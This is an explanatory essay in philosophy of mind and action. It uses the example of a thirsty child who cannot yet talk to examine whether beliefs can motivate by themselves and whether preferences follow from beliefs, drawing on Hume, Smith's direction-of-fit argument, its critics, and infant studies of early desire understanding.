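# Beliefs, drives and preferences: what moves an agent to act, and whether what it wants follows from what it believes

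## What are beliefs, drives, desires and preferences?

We usually explain an action by what the agent believes and what she wants. For example, a woman walks to the shop because she wants milk and believes that the shop sells it. On a view that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, her belief only represents how things are, and a drive or a desire makes her act. Economists and decision theorists work mostly with preferences, which rank outcomes, and ask what an agent should choose given her preferences and beliefs. Whether preferences follow from beliefs is a separate question from what makes an agent act, though the two are easy to confuse.

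### A thirsty child

Suppose a child who cannot yet talk has drunk nothing for some hours. She sees a cup of water beside a toy and reaches for the cup. Children grab at what they want before they have the words for it, and they start to use the word "want" at around two, according to an article in Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam student magazine.

When a person's body is short of water, she has a bodily need, which is a physical condition rather than a state of mind. The need can exist without moving her to act, as when a sick child needs fluid but refuses it. Normally, though, it causes thirst, which is a drive. A drive is a motivational state that the body's condition triggers and that pushes a person to act, even if she doesn't put it into words. The lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion* group thirst with hunger, satiety, aversion and disgust as "primary motivational states". These states are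 linked to biological needs, not all of them are learned, and learning can change them only within limits. Desires are easier to change, and even fashion can alter them.

A desire is a state directed at some outcome that disposes the person who has it to bring that outcome about. The child desires to drink the water in front of her. Desires cover a far wider range of outcomes than drives do, since people also desire news of an old friend or the end of injustice, and no bodily shortage triggers either desire.

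People disagree about how much drives differ from desires. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post on the work of the philosopher Kim Sterelny, distinguishes them by representation. A drive such as hunger is pure feeling, while a preference (the post's word for what this report calls a desire) represents a goal that the animal deliberately pursues. Sterelny argues that some goals have no common sensory mark. A primate can rise in its group in many ways that look nothing alike, so there is no shared cue for a drive to respond to. He also holds that the strongest drive determines the action and the others have no effect, whereas an animal that represents its goals can pursue one while making allowance for the rest. The post's author doesn't see why balancing goals should require representation, and suspects that the claim is partly stipulation. If the distinction holds, the child's thirst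 must first give her a goal, which can then combine with her beliefs to produce deliberate action.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a creature without language has such a goal. A reader of the post gave the example of bears in California's national parks, which learned within living memory that campers hang their food from trees and now look for the ropes. The reader thought bears might manage this without representing any goal, but the post's author could not see how else to explain such flexible behaviour. Likewise, if the child pulls the tablecloth to bring the cup within reach, or turns to an adult and points, a desire for an outcome explains her behaviour better than a mere push toward movement does.

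She also believes that the cup holds water. A belief is a state that represents how things are and can be true or false, and hers is false if the cup is empty or holds vinegar. To act, she also needs a belief about means, namely that reaching will bring the cup to her. The lecture slides *What Are Preferences?* describe goal-directed action as depending on a belief that the action leads to the outcome and a desire for that outcome. *Young children's reasoning about beliefs*, by Wellman and Bartsch, describes a similar division in everyday psychology, where perception contributes to beliefs, while physiology and basic emotions contribute to desires.

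If the cup turns out to be empty, the child's belief is wrong and she should revise it, but her desire is not at fault and leads her to look for water elsewhere. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. According to the summary on PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* page, beliefs function to represent the world accurately, and desires function to make the world fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) likens beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives, but finds no consensus on what the comparison literally means. One proposal explains it by whether the mind or the world ought to conform to the other, and another by which tends to cause changes in the other.

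The definition of desire above follows the most widely held theory, according to which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The theory has known difficulties. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may become disposed to serve that way, even though she does not want to double-fault. Someone might also wish that pi were a rational number, although no action could bring that about. Rival theories explain desire mainly in terms of pleasure, attention, learning or the appearance of goodness.

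The claim that every action needs a desire means more under some theories of desire than others. According to PhilPapers, philosophers often use "desire" for any mental state that motivates. In that sense, the claim is close to true by definition. If a desire must involve some pleasure at the prospect, the claim could be false, and a parent who goes to a dull school meeting only because she judges that she should may be a counterexample.

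### One object or two

A preference ranks one option or outcome over another, as when the child prefers the cup to the toy. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), treat preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y", which logicians write X ≻ Y. The relation is asymmetric, so the child does not also prefer the toy to the cup.

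A desire, by contrast, has one object. The child may want both the cup and the toy and still prefer the cup. She may also prefer a lukewarm bath to a cold one when she wants neither. A preference can concern a single respect or the options as a whole. The child may prefer the toy as something to look at but prefer the cup all things considered.

Ordinary speech blurs some of these distinctions. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) finds four main concepts of preference in use. He notes that we often learn what people prefer by asking which option they would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. An adult could answer each question differently, and only the third is explicitly about what she believes.

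Philosophers disagree about whether desire, which can have a single object, or preference, which compares two, is more fundamental. If desire is, preferring the cup can be explained as wanting it more. On the action-based theory, one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when she believes that she can satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. The child's reach for the cup then shows that the child has two desires of unequal strength, and the preference consists only in having those desires with those strengths.

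One can also start with preference and define one-place notions such as goodness and desire from it. In 1919, Albert Brogan proposed that a state of affairs p is good if it is better than its absence, in symbols p ≻ ¬p. Similarly, wanting water would be preferring drinking to not drinking. Decision theory also derives an agent's utilities, numbers that represent how much she values each outcome, from her preferences. If her preferences are consistent in certain ways, a large enough set of pairwise preferences fixes how strong each one is. Economists had a practical reason to start with preferences. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings.

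The limits of memory give a reason to favour the one-place notion. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock supposes that 150 simple features of the world matter to an agent, each with two possible settings. If she stored a ranking, it would need a place for every combination whose value differs from that of its parts. She could not work out those places from the ranks of the single features, because ranks do not add. If water comes third on a list and the toy ninth, she still cannot tell where the two together belong. Pollock puts the size of such a ranking at 2³⁰⁰ entries or more. (His count includes combinations that contradict themselves; without them the total is 3¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁷¹, which is still far too many to store.) Numerical values can be added, so an agent that stores them needs only about 300 entries, plus a few for cases where features interact, such as vanilla ice cream eaten straight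 after a dill pickle. Pollock concludes that people compute their preferences from stored values. His argument is about what a finite brain can store, so a decision theorist who defines utility from preference can accept it and keep that definition.

### Basic and derived preferences

The child prefers the cup because she believes it will get her a drink. This is a derived preference, which is a preference for something because of what the agent believes it leads to. A basic preference is for something for its own sake. Her preference for quenching her thirst over staying thirsty is plausibly basic. Philosophers also call basic preferences "intrinsic" and derived ones "instrumental" or "extrinsic".

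We can tell derived preferences from basic ones by taking away the belief and seeing whether the preference remains. If the child learns that the cup is empty, a purely derived preference for it disappears. If she still favours the cup over the toy, her preference may have been partly basic, perhaps because she likes the cup's colour. Mixed cases are common. For example, a father may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep if she did badly.

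Derived desires arise through reasoning, which need not be conscious. If a rational person wants q and comes to believe that p would make q more likely, she will come to want p. Other things being equal, she wants p more strongly the more she wants q and the more useful p seems. Another kind of derived desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "realizer desire", is for an instance of what someone already wants rather than a means to it. The child's desire to drink the water in this cup is an example, and it counts as derived because it rests on the belief that the cup contains water.

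People can acquire basic desires after birth. For example, an ice hockey fan may want the Columbus Blue Jackets to win for its own sake, though nobody is born with that desire.

### Two claims about the child

The first claim is that beliefs are inert and drives cause action. Taken literally, the claim about drives is too narrow, because most of what adults do, such as signing a lease, isn't caused by a bodily drive. Its defenders therefore usually speak of desires instead. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a strong version of the Humean theory of motivation, in which the only mental states that action requires are a desire and an appropriate belief about how to satisfy it.

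A belief is inert if it cannot produce action unless a desire is also present. Bromwich, writing about moral judgement, describes belief as a state "generally thought to be motivationally inert". An inert belief can still have effects. The child's belief about the cup determines where her hand goes, and if she believed that the water was in a bottle behind her, the same thirst would make her turn round. Beliefs also produce other beliefs, and surprise when they prove wrong. Calling her belief inert means only that she would not reach for the cup if she kept the belief but had no desire that bears on the cup.

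A desire also needs a belief to produce action, because someone who wants something but has no belief about how to get it has no particular action to take. The claim that desires, rather than beliefs, move people to act therefore needs more support than the fact that action takes both. Hume argued for it on the ground that reason alone can never move the will. Some philosophers reply that judging something to be good or obligatory can move a person without any prior desire.

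The second claim is that preferences are downstream of beliefs. "Downstream" can mean at least three things, and the claim is much bolder in some senses than in others.

In the causal sense, a change of belief brings about a change of preference. The child tips the cup, sees that it is empty and turns to the toy. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give the example of a shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well drop the preference if she stops believing this. The causal sense does not specify how the change comes about, and it allows preferences to change without any change of belief. Once the child has drunk her fill, she may prefer the toy even though her beliefs about the cup and its contents have not changed.

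In the more specific, computational sense, an agent works out her preference from her beliefs and her basic preferences. Decision theory supplies a formula for this, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Beliefs alone don't determine the preference, so two children who believe the same things about the cup and the toy will rank them differently if only one of them is thirsty. A Humean can accept this, and Sinhababu adds a similar thesis, that reasoning can yield a changed desire only if a desire is among its premises.

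In the identity sense, a preference is itself a belief, for example the belief that drinking would be better than playing. On this view, a preference can be mistaken in the same way as any other belief, even if it doesn't rest on a false belief about consequences.

The child shows that one can accept the computational sense and reject the identity sense. Her preference for the cup comes from a belief that it holds water and a basic preference for drinking over going thirsty. Changing either changes her preference for the cup, but it does not follow that this preference is a belief. If the cup is empty, her belief about it is false, but her preference is only ill-informed. One can also describe everything that went into the preference without attributing to her any thought about what is better than what. A defender of the identity sense would answer that she does have such a thought in some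 wordless form, or that her state is too primitive to count as a preference. One can also accept the identity sense and reject the computational one, since a person might simply see that kindness is better than cruelty, and prefer it, without computing anything.

The causal and computational senses are compatible with the claim that beliefs are inert, because both allow for a basic preference that is not a belief. The identity sense is harder to reconcile with that claim, at least if it extends to basic preferences. If the child's preference for drinking is a belief and moves her hand, then either some beliefs are not inert or the desire that every action needs is itself a belief.

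## Why think a belief cannot cause action by itself?

The claim that a belief cannot cause action by itself goes back to a short section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The philosopher Michael Smith published the best-known modern argument for it in 1987. Smith calls his view Humean, but he doesn't reuse Hume's reasoning, and an objection to one argument often doesn't apply to the other.

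### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never move the will, and that reason can never oppose a passion in directing it. He uses "passion" for a broad class of states that includes desires, aversions and emotions. He was writing against a traditional view that people are virtuous only so far as their reason masters their passions.

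Hume uses "reason" to mean the faculty that discovers truths. Sometimes it works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and sometimes it learns from experience what causes what. He thinks mathematics by itself moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt, so the arithmetic affects his conduct only by informing his beliefs about causes and effects. Those beliefs don't move anyone by themselves either. Suppose a woman learns that salt water rusts iron. If she doesn't care whether iron rusts, she will do nothing about it. If she owns an iron boat, she may paint the hull, but her concern for the boat is what moves her to act, and what she has learned only directs her action.

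Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back. Only an opposing impulse can stop an impulse, so reason could restrain a passion only if it could also produce action. When someone seems torn between reason and passion, the conflict must be between two passions. Hume thinks people overlook this because calm passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, can influence what they do while producing hardly any feeling, so they mistake these passions for conclusions of reason.

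From this Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Mattey, commenting on the passage, finds the words "ought only to be" puzzling and suggests Hume may mean that we ought to regard reason only as a slave, because inference is all it can do.

Hume then argues that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything. His anger, he says, refers to other objects no more than his being thirsty, sick or over five feet tall does. He holds that to conflict with reason is to misrepresent something, so no passion can conflict with reason. This is why he says that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. For Hume, we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, either that something exists or that some action will achieve its end, and even then the fault lies in the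 belief.

Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions suggests that passions come first and reason then serves them. But he also says that "the prospect of pain or pleasure" from an object makes us feel aversion or attraction toward it. A prospect of pleasure looks much like a belief that something will be pleasant. Someone who has never thought about mangoes may hear that they are delicious and start to want one. Beliefs can also remove wants. Hume says that he may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and that his longing stops once someone convinces him he is mistaken.

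None of this contradicts the claim that beliefs are inert, because the man has a desire by the time he reaches for the mango, but it does raise the question of where that desire came from. Perhaps everyone has a standing desire for pleasure, and learning about the mangoes only directs it towards them. Hume does mention a "general appetite to good, and aversion to evil". Or perhaps human nature makes the belief produce the desire without any earlier desire behind it. In that case a belief can start the chain of causes that leads to action, but a desire is still needed to complete it. Hume's wording fits either account. A philosopher who accepts the second can still claim that beliefs are inert, but she should be wary of calling reason "the slave of the passions".

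Modern Humeans cannot easily use Hume's argument about representation. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a thesis from Durham University, draws on the philosopher Millgram to explain why. On Millgram's reading, Hume's passions have no content at all. Thirst is a good example for Hume, since a bare drive need not be about anything. But modern Humeans think that desires have content. The thirsty child desires that she drink the water in the cup, and it is not obvious why reasoning could not affect a state with that content. Hume also assumes what his opponents deny when he says that reason deals only with truth and falsehood, because they think it also deals with decisions and intentions, which are neither true nor false.

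The argument would also prove more than most modern Humeans accept. According to Millgram, Hume ends up denying that practical reasoning exists. On this view, someone who learns that a persimmon is unripe and still wants to eat it makes no mistake. Most people would lose the desire, but only because people happen to work that way. Few philosophers today would go so far, and Smith does not.

### Smith's argument from goals

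Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, starts from what it is to act for a reason. A reason in this sense is different from Hume's faculty of reason, and it can be either normative or motivating. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, illustrates the distinction with a man who is standing on someone's foot. The man has a *normative* reason to get off, which is a consideration that counts in favour of doing so. His *motivating* reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the person and believes that standing there does so. Smith's theory is about motivating reasons. On this theory, a person has a motivating reason to do something only if she has a desire and a suitably related belief that doing it would satisfy that desire.

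Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out the steps by which Smith argues for this. With the conclusion spelled out, they run as follows:

1. Having a motivating reason involves, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.
4. So having a motivating reason involves, among other things, having a desire.

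It is fairly easy to accept that someone who acts for a reason is trying to achieve something, and that if the world does not match her goal, she has to change the world. Most of the dispute is about whether only a desire can give her a goal. Someone who thinks moral beliefs can move people will say that a person's belief that she ought to visit her sick aunt itself gives her the goal of visiting. Smith therefore needs an account of belief and desire that rules this out.

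He finds it in direction of fit, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists should match. If the man's list says bread and he buys rice, the mistake is in what he did, and he can correct it by going back for bread. If the detective writes down bread when the man has bought rice, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing the word. A desire is like the man's list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

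Smith wanted to explain the difference between belief and desire without relying on the metaphor of fitting or on Anscombe's idea of where the mistake lies, so he described what the two states tend to do. When someone has a perception that not-*p*, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, whereas a desire that *p* tends to endure and disposes her to bring it about that *p*. Let *p* be "I am drinking water". If the thirsty child perceives that she is not drinking, any belief that she is drinking will tend to disappear, but her desire to drink will tend to remain, and it disposes her to reach for the cup.

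Smith's definition leaves out how desires feel, which lets him answer an older objection by Mark Platts. Platts observed that people often do things because they think them desirable, without noticing any desire to do them. If a Humean insists that they still desire these things, Platts says, the claim is either false to their experience or empty. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* recounts Smith's reply that people can have desires they neither feel nor know about. In one of his examples, a man prefers a certain newspaper stand because he can look at himself in its mirrors. He sincerely denies this, but he loses interest in the stand when the mirrors are removed. In another, a father still desires that his children do well when he isn't thinking about them. These examples answer the charge that the Humean's claim is false. To show that it isn't empty, Smith also needs some independent reason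 to think that an unfelt desire is always present, which the argument from goals is supposed to supply.

### Do beliefs vanish and desires endure?

In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) test Smith's definition by describing several people whose beliefs or desires don't behave as the definition requires.

Fred is sure it will not rain, and he stays just as confident when he sees black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole is sure God exists, and remains so although she admits that the existence of evil makes it appear otherwise. By Smith's definition, their states behave like desires, but it would be odd to conclude that they merely wish their claims were true. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could shake him. Unlike Fred and Nicole, he isn't being stubborn. Beliefs in necessary truths may have no tendency to give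 way to appearances, and it is hard to see why they should.

Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, only as long as they are winning. When they start to lose, she stops wanting them to win. Her desire disappears just as a belief is supposed to, yet while it lasts she does not merely believe that the team will win. Sobel and Copp argue that even if Sue really wants to support whichever team wins, she can satisfy that desire only by coming to want a particular team to win, and the desire for that team's victory is the one that disappears. Smith has suggested that someone who desires a thing will also be willing to buy lottery tickets that offer it as a prize. This doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to win a real contest, and no lottery can award that.

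Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, offers another example of a desire that disappears in response to the facts. Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier by outside measures. Sen suggested that the women were content with less because they knew that health care was less available to them. Law concludes that their desire for good care had disappeared. Sue's desire is a cleaner example, because the women's ratings are weak evidence for Law's conclusion. A woman who has stopped expecting treatment might still accept it gladly if offered.

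Smith can reply that his definition covers only what beliefs and desires *tend* to do. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, but a lump is still sugar if it stays whole because the water is already saturated with sugar. Perhaps stubbornness interferes with Fred's belief in a similar way. Law accepts that this is the best way to understand "tends", but he thinks that some beliefs lack the tendency. He imagines drawing two lines on a board with a metre-stick and checking that they are equal. He then adds the end marks of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make the lines look unequal, but he still believes that they are equal. He isn't being stubborn, and we have no reason to suppose that something is suppressing a hidden tendency to change his mind.

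### The trouble with "perception"

Sobel and Copp argue that rewording the definition cannot solve these problems, because Smith has to specify what sort of state displaces a belief. In his 1987 version, it is a perception that not-*p*. But we would not describe someone as perceiving that the road is wet unless she believed it was wet. The definition then amounts to the claim that a belief that *p* tends to give way to a belief that not-*p*, which is true but uses the notion of belief to explain what a belief is.

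When Smith restated the argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994), he instead wrote of a perception "with the content that not *p*". Someone can have a perception with the content that the road is wet and take it to be an illusion, so the definition is no longer circular. But now it gives the wrong results. An experienced driver on a hot day often sees what look like puddles ahead, yet she has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. So the perception is either already a belief, which makes the definition circular, or a mere appearance, which need not make someone give up a belief.

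Sobel and Copp argue that even an intermediate state, such as a perception that the person takes as evidence, involves a belief, because to take something as evidence that not-*p* is to believe that it counts in favour of believing not-*p*. A defender who says that the driver's knowledge of mirages interferes with a tendency that her belief still has faces the same difficulty. He has to say when an appearance will dislodge a belief, and the natural answer is that it will do so unless the person believes that the appearance is misleading.

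One could also propose that a state is a belief if it gives way to some state with the opposite content, whatever kind of state that is. A belief that *p* ends when a belief that not-*p* arrives, while a desire that *p* seems to survive both a belief that not-*p* and a desire that not-*p*, since people often have conflicting desires. Sobel and Copp find exceptions when they consider other attitudes. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to end an intention to visit, but an intention is arguably not a belief. Contentment with never having seen Paris tends to end the desire to see it, so the test would count that desire as a belief.

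How much this circularity matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. Sobel and Copp mention that Lloyd Humberstone, who has also written on direction of fit, did not think Smith was trying to analyse the concept of belief. On that reading the circularity is harmless, because one can describe how beliefs differ from desires while assuming we know what a belief is. Sobel and Copp read Smith as answering the question "What is a desire?", and an answer to that question should not assume we already know how desires differ from beliefs.

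### Does it help to say what beliefs ought to do?

Even if Fred doesn't give up his belief in the face of the evidence, perhaps he ought to. Several philosophers therefore treat direction of fit as normative, as Anscombe did in speaking of mistakes. Nick Zangwill proposed in 1998 that a state is a belief that *p* only if the perceptual experience that *p* would make the state rational, and a desire that *p* only if the state would by itself make it rational to intend to bring *p* about. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory 2012) raises problems for both Smith's analysis and Humberstone's, and also argues for a normative account. Smith avoids this route. According to Law, this is because he wants to use belief and desire to explain what normative judgements are, so he can't define belief and desire in terms of norms.

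The repair still faces the dilemma about perception. The driver ought to keep believing that the road is dry, however wet it looks. Law concludes that beliefs ought to give way only to perceptions that are accurate or that we have no independent reason to doubt, but he thinks this is just the familiar advice to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence. Zangwill likewise needs an experience that is not itself a belief but bears on other beliefs just as a belief would. Sobel and Copp doubt that any such state exists.

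Sobel and Copp also think that the normative account gets the order of explanation wrong. Murder is wrong because of features that distinguish it from other killings, and its wrongness is not one of those features. Similarly, if a belief ought to track the world and a desire need not, something about beliefs must make this so. A defender could answer that norms do make some things what they are. A bishop in chess, for example, is whatever piece the rules allow to move only diagonally. But the rules of chess are conventions that people could have made differently. It is much less plausible that a thirsty child's belief is a belief because of a rule of that sort, so Sobel and Copp's objection seems to me stronger than this reply.

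### Could one state be both a belief and a desire?

Even a perfect account of how beliefs differ from desires would not show that no mental state can be both. Some philosophers hold that moral judgements are both. They call such a state a "besire" because it represents how things are, as a belief does, and moves its owner to act, as a desire does. If besires exist, an agent could have a goal without having a desire separate from its beliefs.

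Smith calls the idea of a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, "plain incoherent". When someone perceives that not-*p*, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to endure. A besire would therefore have to tend both to disappear and to endure, which no state could do.

Bromwich grants that a state could not both respond to evidence about a proposition and move someone to make that same proposition true, but she denies that anyone who believes in besires needs it to. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up this belief if she came across a decisive reason to think it false, but the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. So the state can respond to evidence about one proposition and move her to bring about another. Holton makes the same criticism, noting that a person who believes that racism is wrong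 wants there to be less of it and doesn't set out to affect whether it is wrong. The reply seems right to me, and it is enough to defeat the charge of incoherence.

Law thinks that even a state with a single content could have both directions of fit, if direction of fit is a matter of norms. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along a wall, and you manage to believe it. You ought to drop the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because it makes you rich. These are different kinds of "ought", so a single state can be subject to both. The example shows that the norms are compatible, but it gives less support to besires (states that are both beliefs and desires), since believing in the pixies does not dispose you to put pixies on the wall.

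Smith also has a fallback argument. If moral beliefs were besires, nobody could have the belief without the motivation, but he thinks depression can remove someone's motivation while leaving her moral outlook intact. Bromwich replies that Smith asserts, but does not show, that depression leaves moral judgement intact. Patients who seem to know what to do yet do not act would be the natural evidence, but whether they support Smith depends on the clinical details.

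Holton thinks that without the charge of incoherence, Smith is left with an appeal to simplicity, on which we shouldn't admit besires because they explain nothing that beliefs and desires do not. It is not clear how strong this argument is. Someone who accepts besires adds a third kind of state, which counts against her. But she needs only one state to explain why a person opposes racism, where the Humean needs a belief and a desire. Bromwich also denies that she is adding a kind, because on her view besires are just ordinary moral beliefs.

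She goes further than the usual defence of besires by holding that *all* beliefs can motivate without a separate desire, so she does not have to explain why moral beliefs should be special. She argues that we cannot make sense of a belief that disposes its owner to nothing. Her example is a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are an endangered species of marine turtle. But Margot shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew that they were endangered. She later remarks that she hadn't realised that any marine turtles were dying out, and she is not surprised when she seems to read that she was wrong about flatbacks. It is hard to see in what sense Margot believes that flatbacks are endangered.

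A Humean can agree about Margot. Much of what she lacks, such as surprise and the ability to draw an obvious conclusion, isn't action, and Humeans don't claim that beliefs have no effects at all. Shaking her head is an action, and Bromwich specifies that Margot has no desire to be dishonest or submissive. But the Humean will say that an honest answer also depends on a desire to tell her colleague the truth, or at least to answer the question. Bromwich also says that a belief disposes a person to act as if its content were true. But a child who believes that a cup is full may act as if it is full by drinking from it or by keeping it away from her drawing. Her belief doesn't determine which she does, so the disposition doesn't give her a goal.

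### If direction of fit does not define desire

Sobel and Copp leave open the possibility that an account of their functions could separate beliefs from desires. They suggest that each has many roles and that the two differ broadly across those roles, for example in the inferences they support. A patient who believes that she will have an operation and that it will hurt should conclude that she will be in pain, but if she wants the operation and believes that it will hurt, it does not follow that she wants the pain. Direction of fit may still be useful as a metaphor that gives an intuitive sense of the difference.

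The effect on Smith's argument is more serious. He can still say that a person who acts for a reason has a goal and that the world must fit it, but he can no longer rule out by definition that a belief supplies the goal. An opponent can accept everything he says about goals and still hold that a belief about what she ought to do can move her without a separate desire.

Hume's point about indifference is stronger. Learning that salt water rusts iron does seem to leave a person unmoved if she cares about neither, and the dispute over direction of fit doesn't change that. But the point concerns beliefs about cause and effect, and it doesn't obviously extend to the belief that something is good or obligatory, because a person who holds such a belief may not be indifferent. To rule out that those beliefs motivate by themselves, Hume relies on more general claims about what reason can do and what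 passions are, some of which modern Humeans reject.

One can also defend the theory by using the word "desire" more broadly. When critics pointed out that the world must also fit hopes and wishes, which are not desires, Smith replaced "desire" with the broader term "pro-attitude". Holton warns that if a pro-attitude is just whatever gets someone to act, the theory becomes trivial, as it does with the broadest sense of "desire". If pro-attitudes have some further feature in common, it is an open question whether every action involves one. Holton mentions Quinn's case of a man who compulsively switches on every radio he finds and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. We would hesitate to say that he *wants* the radios on. Smith might reply that such behaviour isn't intentional, but intentions are harder to dismiss as a counterexample. Someone who intends to get up at six plausibly acts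 on that intention, and intentions are under our control in a way that desires are not.

Pettit soon responded in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987). He praised the clarity of Smith's paper but argued that it missed the central issue between Humeans and anti-Humeans and did not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

Nearly four decades on, Smith still thinks Hume was right. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up much of his 1994 book, including its account of how we can criticise a desire for something for its own sake. But he still holds that a motivating reason consists of two distinct states, a desire for something for its own sake and a belief about means. He also replies to philosophers who hold that the reasons that move us are the considerations we attend to when we deliberate. A woman who helps a stranger may think only about the stranger's need, not about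 her own desires. Smith says that her desire to help people in need and her belief that she can help this one are in the background, and that together they explain why the stranger's need moves her.

This is a good answer to someone who wants to explain action by considerations instead of mental states. It is weaker against a defender of besires, who can agree that something in the background explains the woman's action but claim that it is a single state. Smith adds that some agents act without deliberating, and that we need desires and beliefs to explain what they do. The child who cannot yet talk is plausibly one of them. She is unlikely to have any view about what she ought to do when she reaches for the cup, so a moral belief is unlikely to be what moves her.

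## What does the child who wants water before saying so show?

The thirsty child also suggests a short argument for separating wants from beliefs:

1. She acts to get water, so she wants it.
2. She cannot yet say or think "I want water", so she does not believe that she wants it.
3. So her want does not depend on a belief about the want.

The conclusion leaves open whether the child needs other beliefs, such as the belief that the cup holds water. It concerns only one child, but one clear case refutes the claim that nobody can want something without believing that they want it.

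We have some reason to expect the conclusion to be true before we look at any children. A belief that one wants water is true only if one does want it, so normally the want has to be there first. One exception is a boy who believes his mother when she tells him he must be thirsty, and only then starts to want a drink. But if every want began this way, every belief that one wants something would start out false.

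### Asking for water before saying "want"

From birth, babies cry when they are hungry and settle when fed. This shows that they have drives, but it is weak evidence of a desire. Wellman and Woolley (1990), in *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs*, distinguish the two by whether the state has a particular object. An apple or a banana will do for someone who is hungry, but a banana will not satisfy someone who wants an apple. By this test, a baby who cries from thirst and accepts any drink may have only a drive, whereas a child who pushes milk away and keeps pointing at the water has a desire.

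Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, review earlier observations of how children begin to ask for things. Between nine and twelve months, infants begin to point, often glancing at the other person as if to check that she is looking. At around twelve months, they can ask for an object by making grasping motions while looking back and forth between it and an adult. Late in the second year, a child whose request fails will repeat it, add a gesture or try something else. Children also name what they want before they can say that they want it, as Spiegeloog notes of toddlers who call out "water!"

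Repacholi and Gopnik point out that a child might do all this without any idea of other people's minds, just because these signals have worked before. The first step of the argument still holds, because a child who tries one signal after another until she gets the cup wants the cup, whatever she thinks about the adult's mind.

The word "want" comes later, mostly between about 18 months and two years. In Repacholi and Gopnik's study, parents reported that about 14% of the 14-month-olds and 21% of the 18-month-olds used any word for desire. The exact age depends on which uses are counted. Harner and Khemlani, in *How children talk about their desires*, describe a coding scheme by Bartsch and Wellman in which "want that doll" is only a request for the doll, not a genuine reference to a desire. Ferres (2003) applied this scheme to Spanish-speaking children and judged 61% of their uses of *querer*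 ("want") to be genuine. The rest included requests, set phrases and repetitions of what an adult had just said. By 23 months, genuine uses had appeared and the children were also using the word about other people.

Harner and Khemlani sampled 625 uses of "want" and "wanna" by English-speaking children from CHILDES, an archive of recorded conversations with children. They read the seven lines on either side of each use to work out what the child meant. After they excluded unclear cases and children of other ages, 454 uses by children aged two to four remained. In 85% of these, the child was talking about her own desires, and this share did not change reliably with age. Another 8% concerned the person she was talking to, mostly in questions such as "Do you want to play?"

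Children talk about beliefs later, though researchers disagree about how much later. Harner and Khemlani say children first use belief verbs at about three and a half. Wellman and Woolley cite a study by Shatz and colleagues in which children used "think" and "know" to refer to mental states just before they turned three. How often children talk about something does not reliably show whether they understand it. Harner and Khemlani suggest that saying what she wants may get a child food or comfort, while saying what she believes usually gets her nothing.

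### Can she think it before she can say it?

The second step of the argument is an inference from what the child can say to what she can think. Repacholi and Gopnik's main experiment suggests that this inference is unreliable.

They tested 81 infants aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each infant first tried goldfish-shaped crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods, showing pleasure at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli with half of the infants, and the reverse with the other half. Finally, she asked, "Can you give me some?" while holding her hand exactly midway between the two bowls, so the infant had to use her earlier reactions to work out which food she meant.

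Of the 18-month-olds who gave the experimenter any food, 73% gave her the one she had liked. They did almost as well when she liked broccoli (69%) as when she liked crackers (76%). The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers whatever she had liked. When she liked broccoli, only eight of them gave her anything, and seven of those gave her crackers. But 68% of the 14-month-olds and 30% of the 18-month-olds did not respond, so the comparison between the ages leaves out many of the infants tested. Among the 18-month-olds, the younger half did no better than chance when the experimenter liked broccoli, while 92% of the older half gave her broccoli.

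Nearly four in five of the 18-month-olds had no word for desire, and those who had one did no better. A child seems able to think about what someone wants before she can say it. Even the 14-month-olds may have had a limited idea of wanting. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that those who responded may have understood that the experimenter wanted something but assumed that she wanted the same thing they did. If so, a 14-month-old may be able to think that she herself wants a cracker.

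A two-year-old's use of the word "want" also doesn't prove that she has a belief about her own state of mind, since "want water" may be only a request.

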